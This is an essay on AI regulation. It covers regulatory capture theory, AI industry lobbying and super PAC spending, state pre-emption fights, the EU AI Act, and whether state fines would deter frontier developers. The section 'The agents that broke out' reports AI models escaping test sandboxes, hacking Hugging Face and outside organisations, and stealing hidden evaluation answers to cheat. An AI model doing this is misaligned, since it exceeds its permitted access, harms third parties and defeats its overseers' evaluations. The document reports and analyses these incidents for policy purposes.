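Stigler's evidence included the limits that American states put on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the country, limits were looser where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, which trucks could not yet do well. They were also looser where farmers owned many trucks, so an industry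 gets its way less easily when the cost falls on another organised group. Stigler's other test, of which occupations persuaded states to license them, gave weaker results, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

Stigler expected industries to ask the government for protection from new competitors more often than for cash, because cash would attract new firms that would take a share of it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

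The theory applies slightly differently to safety rules, because the public loses protection from a risk when a rule is scrapped. Suppose that scrapping a testing rule would save five AI developers $100 million a year, and would give each of 50 million people an extra one in 10,000 chance of losing $40,000 to a fraud that an untested model made easier. The average loss is again $4 a person. But nobody sees a higher price, and the 5,000 people who lose $40,000 may never connect it with the missing test.

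### Four channels

Industries influence officials in several ways, and bribery is one of the less important ones in rich countries. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts about which ways the AI industry was using in the United States. Most of the experts were researchers or worked at think tanks and advocacy groups.

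Companies shape rules most visibly through lobbying and campaign money. Experts in 13 of the interviews called lobbying and similar advocacy important. They described private meetings, panels and dinners, and one said that politicians feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

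Companies also influence rules through the jobs they offer officials. An official who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to offend it, and a former official knows whom to lobby. Cédric O, a former French minister known for criticising the technology industry, became an adviser to the French AI developer Mistral and a shareholder in it. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Microsoft hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

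Officials also depend on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, which in AI means the dominant companies. A company can influence officials without lying, by choosing which examples to present and which data to keep private. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have all the numbers, much as the military does when critics question its strategy.

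Agenda-setting, or influence over which questions officials ask, came up in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, more than any other kind of influence. If the debate is about how to beat China, or about safety versus innovation, strict rules sound like an obstacle before anyone has proposed one. Developers also publish voluntary safety policies, which legislators may copy. Wei and colleagues don't consider this harmful in itself. A developer that has tried a procedure knows whether it works, though it is unlikely to volunteer one that would stop it releasing a profitable model.

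### Capture has to be shown

Stigler's theory fits so many events that people often apply it without checking. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give the example of an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public and come to see things the railways' way. The letter is evidence only that one lawyer expected the railways to capture the commission, but scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they had.

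Stigler also recommended inferring a law's purpose from who benefits. Nearly every law benefits someone, so people can use this method to blame someone for almost any law. After large American textile firms paid to comply with limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to the rule. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued it as an obstacle to new competitors. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss note that rules also last because they are hard to change or because the public likes them.

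They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest requires, clearly enough for others to dispute it.
2. Show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Few accusations meet this standard. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, says that probably no case meets it without controversy, and that Carpenter and Moss admit this. Even in their own best example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, they find the proof of cause incomplete. The standard will therefore miss some real capture. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think people see capture far too often and then conclude that regulation is hopeless.

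Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $500 million of harm at a cost of $100 million, and lobbying weakens it until it prevents only $300 million at the same cost. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture. The public has lost $200 million of protection, but repealing the rule would leave it another $200 million worse off, after subtracting the rule's cost. If the weakened rule prevented only $50 million of harm, the public would be better off without it, which they call strong capture. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that strong capture is far less common.

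Stigler argued that industries seek regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which companies get regulators to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. Abolishing a rule that protects incumbents may help the public, but if the companies wanted no rule at all, abolishing it achieves their aim.

### What the AI studies can prove

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about corrosive capture, which results in weak rules or none. Most also thought industry had not captured US policy on general-purpose AI at that time, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

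These interviews can't settle the question. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and none of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Some belong to organisations that compete with industry for officials' attention, so they see lobbying up close but may have a reason to exaggerate its power. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty, so they would have disagreed about what the public interest requires. An expert who saw a company lobby against a clause that was later dropped doesn't know whether the clause would have survived without the lobbying.

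In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them by Reuters, published around the negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. Companies' most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

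The total depends heavily on what counts as a mechanism. The list includes hyping technologies and disregarding existing laws. A company that breaks a privacy law has not shaped that law, so Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture. Two people read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They then discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

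News reports also miss what companies do in private. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that the researchers had collected because they concerned capture. It appeared in only 3% of the Reuters articles, even though Wei and colleagues' experts had ranked it near the top. The count therefore reflects what journalists can see more than what companies do.

Birhane and colleagues say that their results don't show whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of them adds that the team can't draw a causal link between corporate capture and citizens' loss of influence. Better evidence would come from comparing successive drafts of a law with dated records of who met the drafters and what they asked for.

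### What the industry spent in 2026

Corporate lobbying expenditure is better documented than its effects. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US government between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

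Lobbying totals don't show what the companies asked for. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of the year, to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. It has also asked for more regulation, and POGO notes that companies differ on how much oversight they favour.

Election spending was much larger. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is a large sum for an election but a very small one for the industry, equal to about 0.02% of the $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing power.

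The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, supports AI safeguards and has received money from Anthropic.

The clearest case of punishment is the spending against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI regulation bill and then ran for Congress. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it to support or oppose him. Bores lost in June, but nobody can say how he would have done without the money, some of which was on his side. He told Sledge that the spending drew attention to AI as an issue. The tactic fits Stigler's theory, and it may also deter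 legislators elsewhere from sponsoring similar bills.

Sledge also reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke the disclosure rules. Such concealment fits Stigler's theory, in which industry influence works best when voters don't notice it.

In the November election, the side backed by the AI and cryptocurrency industries lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Together, the industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The AI groups' biggest bet in the general election, in South Carolina, also lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

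The losses don't prove that the money was useless. Most of the Republicans whom the AI groups backed lost, but it was a bad year for Republicans generally. The industries also spent on many safe seats, whose winners will remember who helped. Still, Stigler's mechanism depends on a public that isn't paying attention. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Stigler expected a direct and informed vote to defeat most favours to industry, and local voters did defeat the data centre industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

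### One federal rule in place of fifty

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, a principle called pre-emption. Several AI companies and investors want Congress to override state AI laws, arguing that a company can't sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules. They are partly right, and following so many rules would be hardest for small companies. A model's dangers also cross state borders, which makes the national government a natural regulator.

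But pre-emption can also be a way to deregulate. Carpenter and Moss point to federal banking regulators who, in the 1990s and early 2000s, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. Whether pre-emption weakens protection depends on what replaces the state laws.

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, which a legislature controlled by industry would be unlikely to do. Republicans tried again that November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), and in December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to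 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill on AI. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

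Some companies want pre-emption, but that alone does not make this draft an example of regulatory capture. Regular federal audits might protect the public better than the state laws they displaced. But Congress could later weaken the audits, or never fund them, while the states remained unable to act. A safer design would automatically lift the suspension of state laws if the audits did not take place.

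No such law has passed. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in November, but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible.

### Softer rules in Europe

The EU passed the most ambitious AI law, the AI Act, and industry has lobbied hard to narrow it. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

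Birhane and colleagues cite two further examples. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models with industry's participation, and successive drafts weakened it until its human rights protections became optional. The Commission also took up industry's call to "simplify" the Act before all of it was in force, and in November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months.

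Industry clearly lobbied for changes here, and policy clearly moved towards what it wanted. Whether the lobbying caused the shift is harder to establish, because European governments had reasons of their own. Many feared falling behind the United States and China, a fear that companies encouraged but did not create, and France had a national champion in Mistral. The standards that companies need in order to comply were also late, which would have justified some delay even without lobbying.

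### The laws that passed anyway

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI developers despite industry lobbying and the threat of federal pre-emption. New York's law is based on Bores's bill, which suggests that the industry can't always buy the rules it wants.

A defender of Stigler can reply that the laws are mild because of industry's influence, and this may be partly right. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed, and a year later he signed a milder one. But Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, including that the bill covered only the largest models, and some independent researchers also thought it was a bad bill. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is a plausible case of weak capture, though there is no proof that lobbying was decisive. Even if it was, California still has a law it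 didn't have before.

### Do large developers want rules that hurt small ones?

Some critics suspect that large developers support regulation because it burdens smaller rivals. If compliance costs every company $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.02% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half.

Some rules have hurt small firms more than large ones. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman notes that large drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. After the 2008 financial crisis, new banking rules drove many small banks out of business. Peltzman does not conclude that these rules were bad, since they may have done more good than harm. Their effect on small firms also does not show that large firms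 asked for them.

There is little evidence that AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator on other grounds, says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed the idea. One dismissed it because developers were not yet making money from their products, which is no longer a good reason. Another said that training runs costing a billion dollars already keep small companies out, which is still true. Wei and colleagues also note that people who accuse large developers of regulatory capture sometimes have a commercial interest in avoiding regulation.

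The state laws are also a poor tool for burdening start-ups, because they put their main duties on the largest developers. A company with that aim would lobby for rules with no size threshold. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company may instead want the law to require what it already does, because that costs it nothing and forces its competitors to catch up. Such a law would benefit the public if the company's practices are good, but it would also discourage anyone from asking for more.

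### Making capture harder

Wei and colleagues recommend that governments hire more technical staff, so that officials can check what companies tell them. This would reduce governments' dependence on industry for information, but companies pay far more and will try to hire the same people. Limits on working for industry after leaving government would help to keep staff independent, though they might also deter good engineers from joining.

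Disclosure rules are a less demanding option. A legislature can require officials to publish their meetings with lobbyists and require political groups to name their donors. Most of the interviewees doubted that disclosure alone would be enough. Journalists and opponents have to read and use the records, as Sledge did with the campaign filings.

Organised opponents may do more than either. In Stigler's study, the limits that railways won on trucks were weaker where farmers owned many trucks. AI developers also face groups with money and lobbyists, including unions and, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out, lawyers, media companies, schools and health care providers. These groups can stop developers from writing the rules alone. But they also have their own interests, and a rule that keeps AI out of legal work to preserve lawyers' fees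 would be capture too.

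## Would today's AI laws deter the companies they cover?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have laws regulating developers of the most capable AI models. Becker's rule is that such a law deters a developer if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. The statutes set the maximum fines, and a few assumptions give a rough figure for the gain. The chance of getting caught is harder to estimate and varies widely from one duty to another.

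### What the three states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers of such models that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must:

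- publish a safety framework on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
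- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

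SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own. Each developer decides in a framework which tests to run and how much risk to accept, and the state can fine it for departing from that framework. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. So a company can lawfully drop a promise it finds too expensive, and it has a reason to promise less in the first place.

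New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and copies most of these duties. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The developers pay for the office, and the office can add reporting rules.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also follows California's model. Its one large addition is a yearly independent audit starting in 2028, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

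| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Commission can evaluate the model |
| Who can seek fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
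| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to halt sales | None | None | None | Yes |

Earlier versions of both state laws allowed larger fines. California's bill cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original version also allowed a penalty of up to $10 million, according to the older text in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), but the legislature later amended it.

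### What a week's head start is worth

For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $50 billion, it is 0.002%.

Suppose a developer's framework promises a safety test that takes a week, and the developer skips it to release a model sooner. The gain depends on three assumptions:

1. The new model raises the company's revenue by 20%.
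2. Half of the extra revenue is profit, after the cost of running the model.
3. Sales lost during a week's delay are lost for good.

A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $9.6 million a week. The new model adds $1.9 million a week, of which $960,000 is profit. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the added profit is $96 million a week. The next table gives the resulting break-even detection probabilities.

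| Fine | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (state laws, first violation) | 96% | Gain is 96 times the fine |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | 32% | Gain is 32 times the fine |
| $10 million (earlier versions in California and New York) | 10% | Gain is about 10 times the fine |
| 3% of revenue (EU maximum) | 6.4% | 6.4% |
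| 0.3% of revenue (a tenth of the EU maximum) | 64% | 64% |

A $1 million fine barely deters the smallest company covered, even if the state is almost certain to catch it. It doesn't deter the larger one at all. Cutting the fine from $10 million to $1 million weakened deterrence for companies near the threshold, but not for the largest developers, which could have ignored either amount.

The EU's maximum fine grows with a company's revenue, so the break-even probability is the same for both companies. But few regulators charge the maximum. The gain from skipping a test also grows with the delay the test would cause. If the promised test took 16 weeks, skipping it would be worth slightly more than 3% of revenue, so even the maximum fine would not remove the gain.

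A developer that skips the test and then reports having run it commits two violations, by departing from its framework and by making a false statement. From 2028, three attorneys general could each seek $1 million for each violation, or $6 million in all. A $6 million penalty would lower the smallest company's break-even probability to 16%, but it is only a sixteenth of the larger company's gain.

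The third assumption matters most, and it could be wrong in either direction. If customers wait a week for the new model, the company loses much less than $96 million. If they sign long contracts with a rival that week, it loses more. But the estimate doesn't need to be precise. Even if the larger company were certain to be caught, the $1 million fine would deter it only if a week's delay cost it about 1% of the estimate or less.

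These sums leave out other losses. Banks and other enterprise customers might well leave after learning that a developer had lied about a safety test. A publicly traded company could also face a securities suit for misleading its investors. Those losses probably outweigh the fine, but they depend on someone finding out.

### Which breaches would anyone notice?

Anyone with a web browser can check whether a developer has published its framework, so a failure to publish would almost certainly be noticed. Compliance is also cheap. The leading developers were already publishing such documents before any state required them, according to the preambles to the California and New York laws. Latham & Watkins expects that, for more than a year, developers ready for those two laws won't need significant new spending to comply with Illinois's. A $1 million fine is probably enough to stop a company from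 quietly taking its framework down.

The Attorney General would probably have to rely on someone inside the company to learn of a skipped test. California bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation or a serious danger. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Once they show that their report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. But these protections cover only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and the legislature removed contractors from the bill. New York's Act has no section on whistleblowers.

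None of the three laws offers informants a reward, although in Dyck and colleagues' study rewards did more than legal protection to encourage whistleblowing. A safety engineer may therefore risk a great deal by coming forward and gain nothing.

The Illinois audit might raise the chance of detection more than any of this. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must describe any material departure from the requirements, and the developer must publish the report within 30 days. If audits caught half of all skipped tests, repeat violations, which carry penalties of up to $3 million, would become unprofitable for companies with revenue below about $780 million but stay profitable for larger ones.

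The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did. Illinois bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and doesn't let the fee depend on the results, but the auditor may still want next year's contract. The state already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act, and it could fix this problem by paying auditors out of the same fund.

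The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or copies, and may redact trade secrets and security details from the version it sends to the state. Latham & Watkins says that few firms will have both the technical knowledge and the independence that the Act requires. The audit covers only whether the developer follows its framework and the Act's other disclosure rules, so a developer whose framework requires little can pass without being careful.

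### Why stopping sales may deter more than a fine

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons as examples. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Models on sale before August 2025 have longer to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

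Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Without that power, a company with something to hide would do best to refuse.

Suppose the company with $50 billion in revenue earns 20% of it in the EU, and half of that is profit. If the Commission stopped all its sales there, the company would lose $96 million in profit a week, as much as it gained by skipping the test. After about 16 weeks, its losses would exceed the largest possible fine. In practice, the Commission would more likely restrict only the model at fault, which would cost the company less.

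A sales ban has other advantages over a fine. Nobody has to estimate the company's gain, because the loss keeps growing until the company complies. A ban also stops the sales the company broke the rule to make, which could continue after it paid a fine. Lost sales show up in the next quarter's results, while a fine may come years later, after appeals and after the managers responsible have collected their bonuses.

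However, the Commission will hesitate to switch off a model that thousands of European firms already rely on to run their business, and the developer knows that. The threat to do so is most believable before release, when nobody depends on the model. A company might also prefer to leave a small market, as Meta's staff considered doing in Taiwan, but few developers could give up the whole EU so easily.

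In New York, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. But the statement contains little more than names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the Act gives the office no power to reject a developer because its models are dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every four minutes.

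The EU has, at least on paper, the kind of severe penalty that Ayres and Braithwaite put at the top of their pyramid, while the state laws go no further than a fine that the largest companies would hardly notice.

### The agents that broke out

The Commission already had a case to consider when its powers took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, they did it to cheat on their evaluation by stealing the hidden answers. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

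By July 31, Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in Reuters's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September, in the first reported use of its new powers, the Commission had asked several developers it did not name about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

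*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on October 14 that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

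According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission wants to know, among other things, whether the agents breached any organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. As of December 6, four months after the powers began, the Commission had opened no formal case and imposed no fine.

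The main legal dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both breaches happened during tests, so several lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The companies' position is weaker if the models were already on sale, because the exemption covers only the time before release. The Next Web described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, which suggests it may already have been released. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real computers. But the companies had meant to contain the agents, and a court might decide that reaching those computers by accident does not count as testing.

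If the exemption covers the breaches, a developer could use its most capable model internally for months before release with little to fear from the Act, and a ban on sales wouldn't affect a model that isn't for sale. The state laws explicitly cover internal use, which developers must address in their frameworks and report on regularly, but the fines are tiny.

The state laws might not have required a report of these breaches anyway. All three define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

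- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

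An agent that breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone, and does less than $1 billion of damage, fits none of the first three categories. Lawyers could argue about whether escaping a test to steal the answers fits the fourth. California's legislature had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. As a result, companies often have no duty to report a near miss, which is when a warning would be most useful.

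It is also unclear how much we can learn from the breaches about the chance of detection. Both companies disclosed them, but a hack, unlike a skipped test, has a victim who may notice it. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, had guessed from the sophistication of the attack that a leading AI lab was behind it. If the Commission fines companies heavily for incidents they disclosed themselves, others may become less willing to disclose, which is the argument Arlen and Kraakman made for leniency. If it lets them off, disclosing becomes an easy way to escape punishment.

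The AI Office at least has few companies to watch. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If ten companies build the most advanced models, that is four officials for each. The officials will struggle to match the developers' technical knowledge, but there are so few developers that none can expect to go unnoticed, as an American restaurant that underpays its staff can.

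### What private suits can do

New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits for violations of their AI laws. California lets only its Attorney General seek fines but has no such express bar, as Wilson Sonsini points out. All three AI laws leave other laws in place, and some of those allow private suits.

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's unfair-competition law and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

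That law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A private plaintiff can ask the court to make the defendant stop the practice and return money it took, but cannot win damages. The plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to show when the harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The non-profits may still be able to meet this requirement, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can do so by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

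The companies can reply that the legislature has already decided how to regulate frontier models, choosing disclosure over a ban in SB 53. California courts won't use the unfair-competition law to forbid something that another statute expressly permits. But SB 53 doesn't expressly permit anyone to develop a dangerous model, and it preserves duties under other laws. The companies' better argument may be that judges shouldn't set the pace of an industry, since courts can decline such cases when deciding them would mean making economic policy. An order would also bind only the five defendants, so a rival outside the court's reach would gain from their restraint, as in the testing game.

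Even if this suit fails, private suits can do things that regulators can't or won't. They don't need an official's permission, so they can go ahead when an attorney general is short of staff, worried about re-election or friendly with the industry. Plaintiffs who get past the early stages can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and some of that evidence may become public. By contrast, all three states exempt developers' incident reports from their public records laws.

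Private suits can also compensate victims, whereas state fines go to the government. An organisation hacked by an escaped agent would have an obvious loss, so it could sue for damages without relying on the unfair-competition law. Bot Mutiny, the news site that published *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), keeps a list of incidents involving OpenAI's agents that already includes a Hugging Face lawsuit.

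Damages have no $1 million cap, so they could change the break-even calculation far more than the state fines do. In Stansbury's figures, private lawsuits over the minimum wage cost employers far more than a typical Labor Department case. Public officials can also use broader laws. The attorneys general who settled with Meta for up to $17 billion did not need an AI statute. The largest developers may well face their heaviest penalty in the United States under laws that don't mention AI.

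However, a damages suit needs a victim who has already suffered a loss, can trace it to a particular model and can afford to sue. This works for a company whose servers an AI agent broke into, but it does much less about a skipped safety test that hasn't hurt anyone yet. A developer that caused a large enough disaster would also be unable to pay the damages.

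## Have AI developers kept their promises and obeyed the law so far?

AI developers wrote most of the safety rules they have worked under, because the first laws on frontier models took effect only in August 2025. Breaking a voluntary promise carries no fine, so by Becker's rule a company would keep one only if doing so costs nothing or is profitable for some other reason. Copyright law carries penalties, but for years nobody knew how judges would apply it to AI training. California's SB 53 is binding, but it has been in force for less than a year.

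### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Nine more companies signed later. They promised, for example, to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to protect model weights (the learned numbers a thief could use to run the model), and to reward outsiders who find flaws.

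Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

| Company | Score |
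|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. A zero on a question means that the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't show that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing any evidence. Some points were also easy to earn. The average for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92%, largely because companies that make neither got the points automatically.

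Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible with eleven zeros and no score above 67%.) A company has a legitimate reason to say little about its security, but not to hide a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, because the programme works only if outsiders know about it. Yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment too.

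All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. This seems to fit Becker's rule, with companies keeping the promises that help sell the product. But the study can't show what the promises changed, because nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed. The companies with the highest scores may have signed first because they already did most of what they were promising.

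### Grades from outside experts

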